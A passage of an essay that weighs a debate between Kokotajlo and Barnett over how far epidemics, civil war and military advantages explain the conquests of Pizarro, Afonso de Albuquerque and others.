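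Whatever the toll, the Inca state still worked in 1532. Atahualpa could keep tens of thousands of men in camp and, on Lakeman's figures, had about 100,000 more elsewhere. His runners brought him detailed reports of the Spaniards. After his capture, thousands of porters and llamas carried gold and silver to Cajamarca for six months on his orders. Pizarro controlled the empire by giving orders to Atahualpa, so his plan depended on the chain of command that Barnett thought had collapsed.

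### How the civil war helped Pizarro

Kokotajlo replied that in Peru the disease "had already swept through" by the time Pizarro arrived, so the worst of the chaos was over and people were rebuilding. He is probably right that the infection had passed, but he is wrong about the chaos. The epidemic's main political effect was the war over the succession, which was only just ending when Pizarro reached Cajamarca.

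The civil war helped the Spaniards most after the ambush. When the Aztecs lost Moctezuma, they chose Cuitláhuac, who drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. No successor did the same in Peru. Atahualpa's generals had slaughtered much of Huáscar's family, and after the ambush they killed Huáscar, their prisoner, apparently on Atahualpa's orders. Many of the nobles who might have rallied behind someone else died at Cajamarca. When Pizarro then executed Atahualpa, two large Inca armies remained in the field with no emperor to direct them.

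Huáscar's side also had good reason to welcome the men who had killed Atahualpa. Manco had spent months hiding from Atahualpa's troops when he came to Pizarro and offered an alliance. He then warned the Spaniards that the general in Cusco meant to burn the city, and they sent cavalry ahead to prevent it.

The disruption also hurt Pizarro. He had hoped to copy Cortés by finding discontented subjects on the coast and marching inland with them, but the war and the disease had killed many potential recruits, and he went to Cajamarca without a native army.

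The epidemic set off the war by killing the emperor and his heir, and it could have done so whether it killed 2% of the population or 50%. Barnett's argument about Peru is therefore more secure than his figures. It would hold even if the epidemic were small or weren't smallpox, as long as both men died of it.

### Would the Incas have fought anyway?

Inca history gives some support to Kokotajlo's answer that civil wars "happen pretty often anyway". An Inca emperor had many sons by many wives, and no fixed rule determined which one succeeded him. Lakeman relies on a popular history, Kim MacQuarrie's *The Last Days of the Incas*, and quotes its claim that "bloody dynastic struggles were expected" among the Incas.

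The chronicles describe several earlier succession disputes. Pachacuti, who founded the empire around 1438, pushed aside the brother their father had preferred, and later passed over one of his own sons for another. Huayna Capac came to the throne as a child in about 1493 and survived one plot on behalf of a half-brother and another by his own regent. Disputed successions were therefore normal, but they were mostly quarrels within the ruling family. None became a war of several years between large armies, so the scale of the war between Huáscar and Atahualpa seems to have been new.

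Even if every succession brought a four-year war, an assumption that favors Kokotajlo, the empire would have been in such a war for roughly one year in eight, because reigns since 1438 had averaged about thirty years. An expedition that arrived at a random time would usually have found an undisputed emperor. The epidemic also made a war more likely than an ordinary royal death would have, because it killed both the emperor and his chosen heir.

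But Kokotajlo also counted rebellions and ordinary wars, and Cortés had found allies in Tlaxcala without any civil war among the Aztecs. The Incas had conquered most of their empire within about sixty years, and many provinces resented them. If the ruling family had been united, Pizarro could still have found allies in the provinces, but he would have had a much harder time installing a puppet emperor.

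### Ten thousand to one

In the numbers reply, Kokotajlo accepts the deaths but denies that they matter much. He originally concluded that a force with a small advantage in technology and cunning can take over a region 10,000 times its size. If disease cut the region's strength by 90%, he said, the conclusion becomes that such a force can take over a region 1,000 times its size in times of chaos, which he found almost as interesting. The table shows the same arithmetic for Peru, starting with an empire of 10 million and Pizarro's 168 men, a ratio of about 60,000 to 1.

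| Loss of strength | Kokotajlo's 10,000 to 1 becomes | Peru's 60,000 to 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 to 1 | 30,000 to 1 |
| 90% | 1,000 to 1 | 6,000 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 10 to 1 | 60 to 1 |

The last row comes from a reader called Alexis, who tried to state exactly where Kokotajlo and Barnett differed. In Alexis's summary, which both accepted, Kokotajlo thinks a society that loses 90% of its people loses about 90% of its power, while Barnett thinks it loses about 99.9%, because the survivors can no longer coordinate. At 10 to 1, a Spanish victory would be impressive but hardly unusual, and the precedent would be much weaker.

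Barnett had sensible reasons for expecting such a collapse. He argued that an epidemic comes from within and sets people against one another, especially if they have no theory of infection and look for someone to blame, whereas an outside enemy tends to unite them. Survivors may be blind or disabled, so the death rate understates the damage. He thought that if 90% of Spaniards had died, an Inca fleet might have taken Madrid. Kokotajlo disagreed, because the Incas would still have lacked the technology and experience.

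Neither man's percentages fit Peru in 1532. Only the estimate Barnett took from Wikipedia comes near a loss of 90% by then, and Kokotajlo later said he remembered the early figure as about 50%. Total population is also a poor measure of the force Pizarro had to beat. At Cajamarca he faced between about 180 and 480 soldiers for each Spaniard. Atahualpa raised that army after the epidemic, so the ratio already reflects any effect of the disease on recruitment. Most of the soldiers stood outside the town and took no part in the battle, so twice as many would probably have made no difference. This strongly supports the numbers reply, but that reply addresses only the part of the objection about numbers, and in Peru the civil war was the more important part.

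### Plagues in other wars

Another reader, andkat, argued that armies fall apart long before they lose 90% of their men. He wrote that military historians generally treat 25% casualties as enough to finish a force, and that premodern armies often broke at much lower losses and suffered most of their deaths while fleeing. He added that the last coherent group in a collapsing society has an overwhelming advantage even without better weapons.

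His figures are for men who see their comrades fall within an afternoon. They apply fairly well to a garrison during a smallpox outbreak but poorly to Atahualpa's army, which had spent the years since the epidemic fighting and winning a war.

Kokotajlo's counter-example was the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of the people in much of Europe from 1347. He admitted that he had not read the history, but predicted that the plague had not led to small bands of adventurers taking over governments. He was broadly right. England and France were back at war within a few years. Egypt suffered terribly, but its Mamluk sultans ruled until 1517. The best exception is the Byzantine Empire, where the Ottomans seized Gallipoli in 1354 and went on to conquer the Balkans. But the Ottomans were already a neighbouring state, and they had gained their foothold by fighting for one side in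 Byzantine civil wars, the first of which began six years before the plague.

The Black Death shows that many societies can lose a third or half of their people and go on functioning. But it is a poor comparison for the conquistadors' situation, because the plague struck would-be conquerors as hard as everyone else, so Europe in 1350 faced no immune invaders.

Another reader raised the plague that began in 541 under the Roman emperor Justinian, which may have stopped him from holding his reconquests in the west and, in later waves, helped the first Muslim empires to expand. Kokotajlo answered that no wandering band of 1,000 men took over the Roman Empire. The Arab conquest of Egypt is closer to such a case than he allowed. The general Amr ibn al-As invaded in 639 with about 4,000 men, and by 642, with reinforcements that brought his army to perhaps 15,000, he had taken one of the richest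 provinces in the world. But the invasion came a century after the first outbreak, and Rome had just fought Persia for about 25 years and lost Egypt for about ten of them. The Arabs also caught the plague, and war explains Egypt's weakness at least as well as plague does.

Barnett's own example was the plague of Athens, which he thought had arguably made the city lose the Peloponnesian War. The disease broke out in 430 BC and killed perhaps a quarter or more of the Athenians. Athens fought on for another twenty-six years, and in 415 it was strong enough to send a huge fleet against Sicily.

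### The prediction on Pizarro

In May 2020, Kokotajlo was 70% confident he would conclude that disease mattered in Peru mostly by reducing the number of native troops and starting a bloody civil war. He meant that Pizarro would have had just as good a chance if the population had been smaller to begin with and a civil war had happened anyway. He later marked this forecast as correct because Prescott's history describes the disease that way.

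The prediction may well be true, but it can't count against Barnett, because it is about a Peru with the civil war but without the epidemic, and the objection is that the epidemic caused the civil war. To test the objection, Kokotajlo needed to estimate Pizarro's chances against a living Huayna Capac, or against Ninan Cuyochi as his accepted successor. He made that kind of estimate for Cortés but never published one for Pizarro.

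The evidence Kokotajlo found supported his other forecasts about Peru. Pizarro had modelled his plan on Cortés's and had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Kokotajlo thought that knowing about Mexico would have prevented three Inca mistakes. They let the Spaniards march past their forts to meet the emperor, they walked unarmed into the ambush, and they went on obeying Atahualpa once he was a prisoner. Disease had little to do with the first two, and they are better evidence for the value of experience than anything he found in Mexico. The third is harder to separate from the civil war, since the Incas had no agreed alternative to Atahualpa.

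Lakeman's essay also treats disease mainly as the cause of the succession crisis. He attributes the Spaniards' victories over much larger Inca forces to technology and tactics, above all cavalry. He describes 40 horsemen near Cusco routing an army of at least 10,000 while losing three horses. Martínez Castilla (2020), in *Ao germe o que é do germe*, criticizes this emphasis, arguing that accounts of the Inca collapse give too much weight to human actions and too little to germs. Lakeman's account of the battles only partly answers this criticism, because it explains how the Spaniards won each fight but not why the empire was so slow to unite against them.

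They also both help and hurt Kokotajlo's case. When andkat told him that he had underrated Spanish arms, Kokotajlo conceded that, judged by results, they were "much much better". He said he had meant that the advantage looked small on paper, since both sides fielded masses of men on foot with shields and bows. That claim is weaker than the one in his post, and the evidence from Peru supports it well.

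## The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean: conquest without an epidemic

The peoples around the Indian Ocean had traded with the Mediterranean since Roman times and had long lived with the same diseases, including smallpox, so Afonso de Albuquerque arrived with no immunity that his enemies lacked. Kokotajlo based one of his replies to the epidemic objection on this case. He argued that disease had helped Europeans in the Americas but not in Africa, Asia or the Middle East, so it was probably a contributing factor and not the main explanation.

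### Afonso's campaigns

Afonso targeted the ports that controlled the ocean's trade routes. Hormuz stood at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, Aden near the mouth of the Red Sea, and Malacca on the strait between India and China. Calicut and Goa were on the west coast of India. The table lists his main attacks and the approximate force sizes.

| Date | Target | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1507 | Hormuz | 6 or 7 ships, about 500 men | The king agrees to pay tribute, but some of Afonso's captains desert and he has to leave |
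| January 1510 | Calicut | About 30 ships, 1,800 men | Defeat, with Afonso badly wounded |
| Early 1510 | Goa | 1,000 Portuguese, 200 Indians | The city gives in almost without a fight; the sultanate of Bijapur retakes it in May |
| November 1510 | Goa | About 1,500 Portuguese, 300 Indians | Afonso storms the city and keeps it |
| July and August 1511 | Malacca | 19 ships, 800 Portuguese, 600 Indians | A first assault fails and a second takes the city |
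| March 1513 | Aden | 1,000 to 1,700 Portuguese, several hundred Indians | Defeat |
| Spring 1515 | Hormuz | About 1,500 Portuguese, 700 Indians | Afonso gains control without a battle |

Afonso was close to ruin in mid-1510. After he lost Goa, the monsoon trapped his fleet in the river below the city for weeks, short of food. Far Outliers' *Goa Falls to Portugal, 1510* (2025), an extract from Roger Crowley's history *Conquerors*, describes how he then met four ships at the island of Anjediva. The king of Portugal had sent them to conquer Malacca, a force Crowley calls "insignificant" for the task. A Florentine on board found Afonso "very displeased at the defeat sustained in Goa". Afonso used the ships in his second attack on the city.

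At Aden his men tried to climb the walls on ladders. According to an early account translated in *A Momentous Journey*, forty of them seized a turret and waited for help, but none came, and they had to jump or climb down by rope.

Most of the figures come from Portuguese chronicles. Afonso's son wrote the most influential one, the *Commentaries*, which Stephens, in *Albuquerque*, notes was the only unchallenged printed authority on Afonso's career for three centuries. The chroniclers were much less reliable about enemy numbers than about Portuguese ones. For the defence of Cochin in 1504, some give 80,000 attackers against as few as 100 Portuguese. The historian Roger Lee de Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, accepts at most 5,000 against about 130, who fought alongside Cochin's small army. That reduces the odds from 800 to 1 to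 less than 40 to 1.

Kokotajlo overstates what Afonso achieved. He says Afonso had completed his plan for the ocean by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year. The Portuguese never took the city, so they never closed the Red Sea to rival merchants. In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo also credited Afonso with beating the Ottoman Empire in several naval battles. But Afonso's predecessor, Francisco de Almeida, won the great naval victory of those years, off Diu in 1509, and he won it against a mainly Egyptian fleet.

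### Sickness on both sides

The Portuguese came closest to being helped by an epidemic at Cochin in 1504. Calicut's army had already lost hundreds of men in its attacks when, by de Jesus's account, disease killed many more. The defenders' victory saved a base that Afonso later depended on. But such outbreaks were common in armies of the time, and this one started after most of the fighting was over.

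The Portuguese did bring one new disease to India, syphilis, which had appeared in Europe only in the 1490s. A sixteenth-century Indian medical text names it after the "Franks", meaning Europeans. Syphilis does its damage over years and it infected the Portuguese too, so it can't have decided any of these battles.

Disease hurt Afonso more than it helped him. Fevers spread among his men while they were building a fort at Malacca, and sickness killed many more on the island of Kamaran in the Red Sea, where the fleet waited after the defeat at Aden. Kokotajlo's reply about the Portuguese is therefore sound on the facts about disease.

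### How Kokotajlo found the case

Kokotajlo predicted a third conqueror, then found Afonso after only about twenty minutes of searching online. Predicting first is better than choosing a case because it fits, but the test was easy to pass because history has plenty of successful conquerors. A harder test would have been to list the European expeditions of the period and predict what share of them succeeded.

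Barnett similarly argued that successful military campaigns are common, so he didn't find Afonso's very unusual or informative about AI. Kokotajlo agreed that luck or genius can explain some campaigns, though not three so close together. But he conceded that if disease explained Cortés's and Pizarro's victories, one could attribute Afonso's to luck or genius "without stretching credibility". This is a large concession because Afonso's case was supposed to show that disease mattered little in the other two conquests, but its value as evidence depends partly on that already being true.

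### Ports and empires

Barnett also objected that Afonso took trading ports, not civilizations. He later counted this as evidence for the epidemic objection, since the Europeans who overthrew empires had the help of an epidemic and Afonso did not.

Kokotajlo asked what difference it made, since Afonso had done a lot of conquering while heavily outnumbered. He added that Malacca was a city-state with more people and soldiers than Afonso had. He is right that it was a city-state. An early account in *A Momentous Journey* describes a small kingdom with a very large city, and says the kingdom broke away from Siam after Muslim merchants grew rich there. But the sultan escaped, and his family kept ruling from Johor, farther south, and fought the Portuguese for years. Afonso had won a city and its customs revenue, whereas Pizarro gained influence over millions of people by capturing Atahualpa.

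Kokotajlo's better answer was that Afonso's advantages were mostly naval, so he won where ships could reach. John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, attributed the naval advantage to sails, arguing that local ships depended on the monsoon, the seasonal wind of the Indian Ocean, while Portuguese ships could sail against the wind. The history doesn't support this very well. Crowley, in Far Outliers' *First Portuguese Toeholds in India* (2025), describes Portuguese ships returning "with the dying of each monsoon", and the monsoon season trapped Afonso at Goa. Arab sailors had also spent centuries using triangular sails, which are good for sailing close to the wind.

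Historians put more weight on guns and ship construction. De Jesus explains that the Portuguese built ships strong enough to fire cannon from their sides, while some Asian ships had no iron nails and were vulnerable to gunfire. The historian Bret Devereaux, in an essay on a strategy game (ACOUP's *Teaching Paradox, Europa Universalis IV, Part IV*, 2021), calls Portuguese warships "functionally unbeatable by anything else afloat in the region". The Portuguese could therefore force merchants to buy a pass, the *cartaz*, or risk losing their ships. They did not have this advantage everywhere in Asia, and in 1522 a Chinese fleet of sturdy junks routed one of their squadrons.

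The Portuguese could also win on land. In 1512 Afonso's ships failed to batter down a fort near Goa that Bijapur's forces had taken, but he won in the field with pikemen and gunners trained in the latest European formations. Later commanders were wary of leaving their boats. At Broach in 1547, about 1,800 Portuguese faced some 5,000 Gujaratis with cavalry, field guns and elephants. The Gujaratis fell back to lure them inland, but the Portuguese governor saw the trap and returned to the landing place, where the Gujaratis refused to fight him. According to de Jesus, Portuguese superiority disappeared as soon as the troops moved away from their ships.

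J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, makes the Portuguese achievement look smaller still. According to the publisher's summary of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak* (London Review Bookshop), Europeans gained supremacy at sea by default, because states that cared about land were largely indifferent to the sea. In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, he stresses local allies and, above all, European deference to powerful states. If he is right, Afonso is a poor example of a weak party beating a strong one, because the strong states hardly competed. But this doesn't fit Goa, where Bijapur retook the city in 1510 and fought for the island again two years later.

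The coastal limit can't settle the argument about disease, because both sides predict it. Unlike the peoples of Mexico and Peru, Asians had the immunities that Europeans had, and their armies had steel, horses and guns. Either difference could explain why Afonso conquered no empire.

### Plassey

Kokotajlo also pointed out that later Europeans, with other advantages, did conquer India. Barnett objected that this happened centuries later, when Europeans had a large technological lead and vast armadas. Kokotajlo answered that the armadas resulted from successful colonization rather than causing it, and gave the example of Plassey. Bengal had not been weakened by an epidemic when Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated its ruler there in June 1757, with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000.

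Clive's odds were much better than those numbers suggest, because he had plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's senior commanders. Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators led most of the army and held their troops back. About twenty of Clive's men died, and Mir Jafar became the new ruler.

Plassey is therefore weak evidence that a small force can beat a large one in a fight, but good evidence for the theory in Kokotajlo's talk that military takeover is largely diplomatic, with the conqueror persuading people to obey him by looking like a better bet than his rivals. The conquest of India was also slow. The Company had been trading there for about 150 years by 1757, and it needed most of another century, Bengal's revenues and large Indian armies to subdue the rest of India.

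### Africa and Yucatán

Malaria and yellow fever complicate Barnett's comparison with Africa, because they killed Europeans there in huge numbers. Between 1817 and 1836 nearly half the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year. In the early 1570s disease wrecked a Portuguese expedition up the Zambezi to seize the gold mines of the Mutapa state. Africa and America therefore differed in the health of the invaders as well as the defenders, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of disease on the defenders.

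Kokotajlo saw that this mattered for his theory too. The theory is safe if disease kept Europeans out of Africa, but the American conquests look more like a fluke if Africans kept them out by ordinary military and political means. Sharman's answer, in StrategyPage's review *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, is that disease and African resistance both kept them out. Fever doesn't explain Portugal's defeat in Morocco. King Sebastian invaded in 1578 with more than 15,000 men, and a Moroccan army with its own guns destroyed his force and killed him.

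Yucatán is a more useful comparison, because the Spaniards had the same weapons there as in Mexico and an epidemic had probably struck as well. Diego de Landa, a friar writing in the 1560s, described a pestilence about fifty years earlier that caused great pustules and may have been smallpox. In 1517 Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition of 110 men, whose commander later died of his wounds. Francisco de Montejo invaded with about 400 men in 1527 and tried again in 1531. By 1535 he had given up, partly because his soldiers were leaving for the gold of Peru. His son did not conquer most of the north until the 1540s, and one Maya kingdom farther south held out until 1697.

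So Spanish arms and a probable epidemic were not enough to conquer Yucatán quickly, probably because it had many small states and no emperor to capture. Each victory gained the Spaniards only one district. This counts equally against the view that disease left American societies open to whoever arrived next and the view that steel and cunning were enough. The evidence against Barnett is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody knows how many people the epidemic killed there.

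### An overdetermined conquest

Devereaux thinks the fall of the American empires was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. He lists germs, steel, horses, ocean-going ships and disciplined formations, and argues that any one of these would have given almost any complex farming society of the Old World an advantage that was likely to be overwhelming. He thinks a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army would have had many of the same advantages if it could have reached the Americas, because Native American armies were thousands of years behind in military technology.

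If this is right, the Spaniards would have won without smallpox, so Barnett is wrong about disease, and a figure like 80% for the epidemic's part in Peru is far too high. But Kokotajlo would be wrong too, because a lead of thousands of years is a huge advantage, not a modest one.

Devereaux's claim is more convincing over decades than over a year or two. The Aztecs nearly destroyed Cortés in 1520 despite his steel and horses, and the Maya drove out Montejo. A kingdom that can keep sending soldiers may well be bound to win eventually. Kokotajlo's argument is about a few hundred men winning quickly, and for them the outcome was much less certain.

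### The expeditions that failed

After his talk, someone asked Kokotajlo whether any would-be conquistadors had failed. He guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He noted that there were no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas for them to find.

This is a fair description of Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander Cortés had beaten in 1520. He took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four reached Mexico eight years later. But other expeditions failed because local people fought them off. Juan Ponce de León tried to settle in Florida in 1521 and died of a wound after local people attacked his colony. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the conquistador Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and kept most of their land for another three centuries, although epidemics struck them too.

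These failures weaken Kokotajlo's argument that three successes so close together can't be luck, though they don't refute the claim that small forces sometimes win. Whether luck could explain the successes depends on how many people tried. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that twenty expeditions set out and each has a 10% chance of conquering something large. The chance that at least two succeed is about 61%, and anyone who studies only the winners will overestimate their skill.

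Afonso's own record is a better guide to the odds because it includes his failures. Of his seven main attacks, three brought lasting gains, two brought gains that he lost within months, and two were defeats. He could survive the defeats because he had ships to retreat to. When Cortés lost Tenochtitlan, he depended on the Tlaxcalans to take him in again.
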